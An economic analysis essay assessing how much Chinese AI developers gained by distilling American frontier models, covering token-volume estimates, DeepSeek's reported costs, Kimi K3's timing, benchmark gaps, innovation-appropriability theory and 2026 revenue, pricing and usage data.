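Anthropic counted exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. Lambert guessed that an exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written on the day of Anthropic's February statement. At that size, the 16 million exchanges would hold 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table applies his guess to each company, including Alibaba, and compares the results with the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune the models it distilled from R1.

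| Company | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Tokens at 25,000 per exchange | Multiple of the R1 students' dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Moonshot | 34 billion | 85 billion | 8 to 20 |
| MiniMax | 130 billion | 325 billion | 30 to 75 |
| Alibaba | 288 billion | 720 billion | 67 to 167 |

The R1 dataset contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. Epoch AI puts the total at around 4 billion tokens, while CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion. The higher estimate equals 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each, so it probably comes from overestimating the examples' length. Training the student models took two or three passes through the data,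 or roughly 9 to 13 billion tokens, but a copier would need to obtain the text only once.

If the three companies had shared the tokens equally, each would have had 8 to 21 times as many as the R1 dataset, by CNAS's own figures. That is one order of magnitude, though CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". The companies' shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, exchanged less text with Claude than it generated for its own student models. Lambert expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suspected that a small team had been experimenting without the rest of the company knowing.

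The larger totals are uncertain too. Anthropic did not define an exchange. If it means a single request, 10,000 tokens could be too many for a short step in an agent's work, or could consist mostly of earlier steps that the software resends each time. At 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the February total would be only 16 billion. Some of the traffic may also have been unrelated to training. Anthropic says the resellers mixed their copying requests with those of ordinary customers, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their everyday work. The totals could also be too low, because Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service. CNAS thinks the true volume across all American providers is far larger.

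Even a small part of these totals would matter in post-training. Lambert helped build the open model Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. He considers ten times that a reasonable amount to use, and he accepts that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve their models.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and its list of teachers

DeepSeek's low reported costs did much to make copying a political issue. The company said that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

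The $5.6 million figure is plausible, but it covers very little. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* reconstructs most of it. V3 needed about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The times that DeepSeek reports in its *Nature* supplement for turning V3 into R1 add up to about 147,000 more chip-hours, or $0.3 million at the same price. These amounts exclude salaries, failed experiments and the chips that DeepSeek bought, so anyone who took $5.6 million as the price of building a competitive AI company was misled, whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

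Adding the price of the data would barely change the total. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 per million output tokens, twice what Moonshot charged (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that price, a dataset the size of the one used to train the R1 students would cost about $86,000. DeepSeek would have avoided the cost of the research behind the teacher model, but no company includes its suppliers' research in its own training bill.

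The agencies' account of which models DeepSeek copied also fits poorly with its release dates. They say that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but it released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before that period ended.

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
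| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

OpenAI did not use the names of the remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". They could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. So at most three of the twelve existed when DeepSeek released the original R1, and three came out after the period in which the agencies say the copying took place. The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models, since DeepSeek kept releasing updates under both names during 2025. The later teachers could have contributed to those updates, but they can't explain the cost that DeepSeek quoted in 2024 or the original R1, which surprised many people in January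 2025.

The list also leaves out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. When R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning traces, and o1 was the obvious source. DeepSeek says that R1's reasoning examples came from an earlier version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning, and that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of V3's pre-training. It admits that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Its denial covers only pre-training, so DeepSeek may still have used an American model's answers to fine-tune V3, and R1 reused part of that fine-tuning data.

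### Core or supplement?

The size of the distillation campaigns shows that copying was worth something to these companies, but not that they depended on it. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of the companies' work. CNAS similarly argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if they went to such trouble for nothing. But the campaigns cost little compared with training a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At $20 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens cost $8 million, and the companies paid less by sharing bulk subscriptions. A sensible company would spend a few million dollars for even a modest improvement.

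In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3, Lambert argues that copied text matters mainly at the start of post-training. A developer fine-tunes its own model on a stronger model's answers to around a million prompts, so that it begins to reason usefully. This helps most in areas where the developer has little experience, such as research-level physics. A long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning follows, in which the model has to generate its own attempts. Those attempts take up most of the computation, and another company's model can't supply them. Lambert expects copied answers to contribute less to the final result as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

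He also doubts that Chinese companies use the best American models as graders during reinforcement learning. Grading by a model is unreliable, and the most expensive models would cost too much to run on so many attempts. Anthropic did see DeepSeek use Claude as a grader, but only for a small number of requests.

Lambert's argument has two weak points. First, early training on copied examples may matter more than its share of the total suggests. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model sometimes finds, so if a few thousand copied examples let a model solve its first hard problems, they could save a great deal of computation later. Second, copiers take more than answers. Anthropic says some asked Claude to create tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and Lambert himself says that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning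 set. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are also far more than a set of a million prompts would need, which suggests that the company was not only collecting example answers.

CNAS gives another reason to think that Chinese developers depend on copying. American laboratories buy expert-written examples and practice environments from specialist companies, and China has far fewer developed suppliers of these. That might be a result of copying as much as a cause, since few companies would pay for something they can get from Claude. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that it is a result, and predicts that Chinese suppliers would appear if there were demand. If that is right, ending distillation would set Chinese developers back temporarily. Independent laboratories would be hurt most, and large companies such as ByteDance less, because they have plenty of their own data.

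Research budgets are no clearer a guide to how much a developer owes to copying. Epoch AI examined figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public. It found that MiniMax's balance between experiments and final training runs was consistent with a company that learns from the leaders, but Z.ai's was not, even though the agencies accuse both of copying.

Copying looks like a valuable supplement for Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, and it probably improved their models' agentic and programming skills, but the public evidence does not support calling it "core". For DeepSeek, the volume that Anthropic reports is too small to show that copying was even a valuable supplement, and the agencies give no figure of their own.

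### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. But Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model.

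Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. Three days later it suspended the model for everyone, because the US government had imposed export controls and Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality. It restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for about 18 days in total, 15 of them after access was restored.

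This rules out any influence on K3's basic design or on most of its pre-training, which takes weeks or months, but leaves room for a late round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek's final training of R1 took about 80 hours on 512 chips, and MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within a day. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers in early July and trained on them before the launch. However, it would have had little time to test the result, and the reinforcement learning that Lambert considers most important would have been largely over.

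The agencies may therefore have good evidence that Moonshot sent many requests to Fable, and Lambert may also be right that those requests contributed little to K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot presented K3 as competitive with Fable 5. A developer usually runs the rival model to make such a comparison, so some requests would be expected even without copying. Older Claude models are a more plausible source of whatever K3 copied. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes five from 2025, and Anthropic had reported 3.4 million exchanges months before Fable existed.

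Moonshot's reply doesn't rule this out. A company representative said that K3's improvement came mainly from original work on its architecture, not from distilling an existing model. The statement appears in a commentary on K3's successor by She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, which lists a new optimiser and new forms of attention among the innovations. These are real research, but a company can invent a better architecture and also fine-tune the model on text generated by another developer's model.

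She Zongming thinks that the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is better evidence. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese developers released no major models for two months, and many people took this as proof that they couldn't progress without copying. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, and it ranked fourth in the world on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The release counts against the view that Chinese progress is all distillation. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot had stopped copying, because Moonshot may have got past the stronger defences, and any text it collected over the summer would still have been useful. The objection about timing no longer applies either, because Fable 5 had been available for more than three months when K3.1 Pro came out.

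### Why test scores can't settle the question

CNAS explains that nobody outside the companies can run the decisive experiment, which is to train the same model with and without the copied data. An analyst would need the Chinese developer's base model, its private training data and the copied outputs, which are scattered among several American companies. Each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly more than a billion by 2027. The result might also be out of date by the time it arrived, because an experiment with today's reasoning traces would provide little evidence about using a teacher model to grade tasks a thousand times longer.

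Comparing finished models is not a reliable way to tell how much their developers copied. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Their developers may have copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but as CNAS points out, they may instead have focused their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

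The style of a model's text is another clue. Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning traces. Epoch AI discusses a method that compares the words and phrases different models overuse. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Such evidence can show that a model was trained on another model's text, but not how the developer got that text. DeepSeek's web data contained OpenAI's answers, so its models could have learned from them even if DeepSeek never queried OpenAI's models. Shared phrases also don't show how much ability a model gained from the copied text.

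The history of the gap is also hard to interpret. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, tracked it in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The report puts the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The lead was smallest when DeepSeek released R1, before most of the copying that Anthropic and the agencies describe, and then it grew. If copying were the main cause of Chinese progress, one would expect the lead to have shrunk over that later period, unless American developers sped up even more. SCSP itself warns that the convergence doesn't establish its cause.

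### How far behind are the followers?

The size of the gap matters whatever produced it, because it determines how long a leading developer can sell something that nobody else has. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI (2026) finds an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

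| Comparison | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo and closed models | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight and closed models, average | Since January 2026 | 4 months, 8 index points | Epoch AI |
| US and Chinese models | November 2025 | About 9 index points | SCSP |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | Mid-2026 | 5 index points | SCSP |

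These figures measure different things. The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, although the best open models are now Chinese. A yearly average also hides how quickly the gap changes with each release. In October Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. By early December the difference was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Depending on the week chosen, the index could be used to argue that China had caught up or that it had fallen far behind.

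The estimated gap depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert estimates that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and Lambert believes that Chinese laboratories do more of this because they need good scores to get noticed. A copied model might also do especially well on public tests, since its developer can ask the original model the kinds of question they contain. Private tests are probably the better guide for a customer with an unusual problem, and on those tests the leaders' advantage lasts about twice as long.

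All of these measures start from a model's release date. The leaders have stronger models that they haven't released, and rivals can't copy the outputs of those models because they don't have access to them.

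## When does an innovator keep the returns from an innovation?

A developer that leads by a few months can sell something nobody else has, but it may not recover its research spending in that time. Economists use "appropriability" to mean the extent to which an innovator can keep the returns from an innovation. Most of their evidence comes from drugs, chemicals, electronics and machinery, industries in which firms have long copied each other's products.

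### Selling information without giving it away

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Economists now call this Arrow's paradox. A customer who does buy the information can reproduce it at little or no cost, so, as Arrow put it, "any one purchaser can destroy the monopoly". A firm that doesn't sell its information still reveals some of it by using it, and employees take more with them when they change jobs.

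A company that sells access to a model can get around the paradox fairly easily. Customers try the model, look at its test scores and keep paying because earlier answers were useful. Arrow expected buyers of information to do roughly this, judging each item by the average value of similar items in the past. It is harder to stop rivals from reproducing the model. A car maker's rivals can take one of its cars apart, but they still have to work out how to manufacture it. A model's answers can go straight into a rival's training data, and the more reasoning they include, the more the rival can use. Developers of closed models therefore withhold the full reasoning traces, although some customers would find them useful. Even so, the answers don't contain everything the developer knows, so copying a frontier model costs far more than reproducing a document.

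Arrow considered what happens if the owner of information is the only one to use it. A developer does this when it keeps its best model for its own research, where no rival can train on the outputs. Arrow thought this was wasteful for society and often bad for the owner too, because other firms may be able to use the information better.

Arrow also pointed out that once information exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on. But at that price nobody would pay for the research. He concluded that private firms would invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for more research. An inventor can charge more easily for knowledge used in a product than for knowledge used in someone else's next invention. Distillation is an example of the latter, since a copier buys a model's answers to build another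 model.

### Why imitators often earn more than innovators

Some innovators lose much more to copying than others. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, Teece begins his explanation with how easily rivals can copy the innovation, which depends on both the law and the technology. Competitors can often invent around a patent at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell its product without revealing how the product is made. Written knowledge also spreads more easily than know-how that people have to demonstrate in person. Teece calls protection "tight" when a technology is relatively easy to protect, like the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and "loose" when protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints.

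A firm with tight protection against imitation has time to correct a bad first design and to acquire whatever else it needs to sell the product. Without that protection, its returns depend heavily on whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. Firms in a young industry try very different designs until buyers come to favour one, as they did with the Model T Ford. Until then, a follower can copy the basic idea, change the design and make its own version the standard. De Havilland's Comet jet entered airline service in 1952, about six years before Boeing's 707, but the design had technical and commercial flaws. By the time Boeing's design had become dominant, de Havilland had invested too much in its own to switch.

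Once there is a dominant design, firms compete more on price, and they need what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. Generic assets, like most of the equipment for making running shoes, are useful for many products, so an innovator can easily buy or hire them. Specialised assets are tied to the innovation, and sometimes each is of little use without the other, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the workshops equipped to repair it. Outside suppliers hesitate to invest in specialised assets because they lose the money if the product fails. A firm that already owns them has a large advantage over an inventor that doesn't.

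EMI, a British music and electronics company, lost its market in this way. It developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was more complex than most hospital equipment, so customers needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. Once the scanner was on the market, they could copy its essential features. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

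An imitator can earn more than the inventor when protection against copying is weak. It avoids much of the research cost, can see which design customers want, and may already have a sales force. Teece argues that if one company controls a specialised asset that everybody needs, it could take all the profit from the innovation.

Frontier AI developers are only partly protected from imitation, because they keep their models' weights secret but sell the outputs. Teece's closest example is the petrochemical industry, where firms that license a production process depend on its inventor for the catalyst because they can't tell from a sample how to make it. Customers of a closed model similarly depend on its developer, but samples of the model's output do help a rival build a substitute. The basic design of language models is also fairly settled and largely public. By Teece's reasoning, complementary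 assets should then have a large influence on who profits.

Data centres are mostly generic assets, because the same chips can run a rival's model. Their owners can still charge high prices while chips are scarce. If a copier publishes its weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to the copy, so data centre owners may collect profits that both the leader and the copier had hoped for. Products built around one model, such as a programming tool, are more specialised and protect the model's developer better. But Teece was writing about single products, whereas a general-purpose model has uses in most industries, and no developer could own the complementary assets for all of them.

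### What firms rely on

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing to rate how well different kinds of protection worked in their industries, from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective").

| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
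| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

For new products, the managers rated lead time, sales and service, and moving down the learning curve (cutting costs through experience) well above patents. Secrecy worked better for processes, which a firm can keep inside its own buildings, than for products. Similarly, a frontier developer can hide its training methods but has to sell its models' outputs.

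Drugs were the main exception, with an average of 6.5 for product patents, compared with 3.4 in computers. Levin and colleagues argue that this is because a firm can easily prove that two molecules are identical, but not that two complex machines do the same work in the same way. A distilled model is more like the machine, because its weights differ from its teacher's and its developer can say that similar answers came from its own research. The managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's new product. They rated independent research highest, at 5.00, followed by reverse engineering at 4.83. Hiring the rival's researchers scored 4.08.

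In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh reported a similar 1994 survey of 1,478 manufacturing research laboratories. Firms relied most on secrecy and lead time, and in most industries they relied least on patents. Secrecy had been the lowest-rated protection for new products in the earlier survey.

These scores are opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Levin and colleagues left out companies without publicly traded securities, so they heard little from start-ups. They suspected that patents matter more to small new firms, which can't easily build up sales and service. OpenAI and Anthropic began without large sales organisations, so the averages for established manufacturers may not apply well to their early years.

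### How much copying usually costs

Even without strong patents, innovators can profit if copying is slow and expensive enough. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports a study he did with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Competitors copied about 60% of the patented products within four years. Patents added less than 20% to the cost of imitation for 23 of the 33 products for which the study had estimates. Yet outside the drug industry, the firms said they would have introduced more than three-quarters of their patented innovations without patent protection.

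The managers in Levin and colleagues' survey gave similar answers about major new products without patents. In 58 of 127 industries, they typically estimated that duplicating such a product would cost 51% to 75% as much as the innovator's research, and in another 40 they estimated 76% to 100%. They typically expected duplication to take one to three years in 89 of 129 industries, and less than six months in only three.

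By that standard, rivals follow frontier models very quickly. Raschka compared release dates and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models. But a rival may have started work long before the leader's release, so a three-month lag can come from two companies working in parallel, with little copying. Mansfield instead counted from the start of the imitator's own research, and Levin and colleagues asked how long a rival would need to have a significant effect on the market.

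The costs aren't directly comparable either. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computation needed for training severalfold. If training were the only expense, the cost of copying would be well below Mansfield's 65%. But Mansfield also counted plant, equipment and the start of marketing. A copier still has to pay for data centres, experiments and customer support, so it would save much less by his definition.

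### How long a lead has to last

An invented example shows how the imitation lag affects profit. A developer spends $3 billion on a model. While no rival matches it, the model earns $400 million a month after running costs. Once a copy of similar ability appears, it earns $50 million a month, and after 12 months it is obsolete. If the copy arrives after L months, the developer's gain in millions of dollars is

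Gain = 400L + 50(12 − L) − 3,000 = 350L − 2,400

The developer gains $1.8 billion if no copy appears within the year, but loses $1.35 billion if one appears after three months. It breaks even if the copy appears after about 6.9 months, and each additional month without a copy adds $350 million.

With these figures, the estimate of whether the leader makes money depends on the choice of benchmark discussed earlier. On public tests, open models are estimated to lag by four to six months, so the leader would lose $1 billion at four months and $300 million at six. The estimate on private tests is eight to ten months, which would give the leader a gain of $400 million to $1.1 billion. Customers don't all need the same abilities, so in practice earnings would probably fall in steps as rivals matched the model at one task after another.

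Only part of such a loss is due to copying. Suppose rivals would have needed eight months to catch up on their own, and distillation lets them catch up in five. Copying then costs the leader three months of unmatched sales, or $1.05 billion. Any estimate of what developers lose to copying therefore depends on how quickly rivals would have caught up without it, which nobody can observe.

Complementary assets help the developer earn more after a copy appears. Customers may stay because they trust the developer's service or have built their work around its tools. Only these later earnings change in the table.

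| Monthly earnings after a copy appears | Gain if the copy takes 3 months | Lag needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$1.35 billion | 6.9 months |
| $150 million | −$450 million | 4.8 months |
| $200 million | 0 | 3 months |
| $250 million | $450 million | 0 |

If the developer still earns $250 million a month once a copy is available, it recovers its $3 billion even if the copy appears on the day of release. Raising monthly earnings after the copy appears from $50 million to $200 million brings in an extra $1.35 billion over nine months, so for this model alone the assets are worthwhile only if they cost less than that. They may also help to sell the next model, which gives established companies an advantage over a start-up with one product.

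A model that becomes obsolete quickly can lose money without any copying. If better models replaced this one after six months, it would lose $600 million even if nobody had matched it before then.

### When being copied can help

The example treats each model as a separate product, but developers build each one on what they learned from earlier models. Bessen and Maskin (2009) show in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* that when innovations build on each other in this way, imitation can speed up innovation and can even benefit the firm that others copy. In their spreadsheet example, Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc, and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus.

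In their model, two firms can each research the same invention. One firm working alone succeeds with probability p₁. If both try, the probability that at least one succeeds rises to p₂, where p₁ < p₂ < 2p₁, because the second firm tries a different approach. Without patents, either firm can copy the other's success for free, and competition leaves each with at most half of the invention's value. If the invention leads to no others, copying discourages some worthwhile research, and a competitor never makes the inventor better off. If each invention makes another possible, the inventor still loses part of its profit from the current invention, but the rival may learn enough from copying to make the next discovery, which the inventor can then copy.

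In an invented example, research costs a firm $100 million half the time and nothing otherwise. The chance of success is 0.5 if one firm tries and 0.7 if two do, and copying leaves each firm half the invention's value. For a single invention, the firm that is readier to invest will pay the $100 million only if the invention is worth at least $571 million, though the research would benefit society if it were worth more than $286 million. With an endless sequence of such inventions, these thresholds fall to $329 million and $164 million. The firm still passes up some worthwhile research, but the range of values at which it does so is about 40% narrower. Bessen and Maskin prove more generally that a sequence of inventions narrows this range, provided that very valuable inventions are not too rare. They need stricter assumptions to show that inventors gain from being copied.

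They also cite some evidence from American software, where court decisions strengthened patent protection in the 1980s and 1990s. Research spending fell relative to sales at the firms that acquired most of the new patents. That doesn't fit the view that stronger protection leads to more research, although the ratio could have fallen because sales grew.

The theory applies only if the innovator still earns something after others copy the innovation, either because imitation takes time or because only a few firms have the specialised capital to enter. Frontier AI partly meets this condition. Copiers need chips and skilled engineers, and they take at least a few months. But once they publish a model's weights, many companies can sell access to it and push down the price.

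For distillation to help innovation in Bessen and Maskin's sense, copies must also differ from the original, and imitators must use the time and money they save to pursue research of their own. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, have developed new forms of attention. But if many developers train on the same few teacher models, their models will probably share strengths and errors, and their research may become more alike.

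A leader benefits from being copied only if it can use what its imitators discover. Chinese developers make this easier by publishing their weights and many of their methods. But the benefit can go to firms that lost nothing. Thinking Machines and the maker of Cursor, two of the American companies known to have used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, are not among those that accuse Moonshot of copying. In the example where copying cost the leader $1.05 billion, its rivals' discoveries would have to cut the cost of its next $3 billion model by about a third to make up for the loss. DeepSeek's new attention mechanism could be worth that much to a leader with nothing as efficient, but the leading American developers keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they already have something as efficient.

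## Have the leading developers lost returns to imitators?

If imitators were taking returns from the leading developers, prices for the same level of ability would be falling, and the leaders' profit margins would be shrinking. Customers would be moving to the imitators' models, and the leaders would have less time to charge a high price for each new model. All of these could also happen without copying, so finding them in the data for 2025 and 2026 would not be enough to show that imitation caused them.

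### Revenues and margins

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the amended prospectus it filed on 2 November before selling shares to the public. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames the loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on computing capacity under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and on $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

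The loss is therefore poor evidence that imitators are taking Anthropic's customers. If they were, Anthropic would have had idle computers, but it was paying extra to get more.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, is a better indicator of lost returns. It fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, and the adjusted margin would have been about 18%. So price cuts can explain very little of the slowdown in growth, but they may have noticeably reduced the margin.

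Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have pressured Anthropic. One of them, OpenAI, increased its revenue by nearly 50% in the quarter to $10 billion, helped by new models and "aggressive price cuts" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also attributes Anthropic's weak quarter to OpenAI's strong new model, Astra, and to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models, which, like the price cuts, could have hurt Anthropic without any copying.

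Chinese developers earn far less than the leading developers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot had recurring revenue of about $300 million a year in June 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year, about 150 times as much. A copier's revenue understates the leader's loss, because a customer who switches to a model at a tenth of the price costs the leader ten dollars for every dollar the copier gains. But even if all of Moonshot's revenue had come from customers who switched from Anthropic at that discount, Anthropic would have lost about 6% of its sales. The true figure could be higher, because Moonshot publishes its weights and other companies also sell access to its models.

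### Falling prices

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the price of AI models fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, after adjusting for ability, speed and other features. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The adjusted price fell because new models offered more for the money, while companies rarely cut the price of models they were already selling.

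Three things determine what a developer charges for an answer of a given quality:

Price = operations per answer × cost per operation × markup

Falling prices can't show how much copying contributed, because other causes also lower prices. Better chips reduce the cost per operation, and better algorithms, such as DeepSeek's new attention mechanism, reduce the number of operations. Competition among the leading developers reduces the markup. Copying can also reduce the number of operations, by giving a small model some of a large model's ability, and it can reduce the markup by adding sellers.

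*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. Its index of quality relative to price roughly quadrupled during 2024 but rose by only 3.5% over the following year. The US agencies date DeepSeek's copying from late 2024, so the campaigns they describe can explain little of the fastest improvement. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out in *Three theses on AI value capture* that the rental price of AI chips was rising in 2026. Cheaper hardware is therefore an unlikely explanation for the most recent price cuts, although newer chips may still do more work for the money.

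The table shows July 2026 list prices collected by Taboga. The last column gives the cost of running each model on every test in the Artificial Analysis index, so it reflects how many tokens the model uses to reach its answers.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
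| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open | $4.40 | $712 |

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot's discount in 2026 was much smaller. Its K3 model cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens, so the tests cost only 29% less. The cheapest model to test was Grok 4.5, a closed model from an American company, so the leaders would face price competition even without Chinese developers.

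In July, Anthropic's Opus model cost 1.7 times as much as Moonshot's best model. By October both companies had lowered their prices, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro. These prices give no evidence that copying was eroding Anthropic's premium over its imitators.

### Where customers went

The clearest sign of erosion in the leading developers' position is their share of usage on OpenRouter. Taboga's estimates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI cover only their closed models.

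| Week beginning | All models, tokens | The four developers, tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

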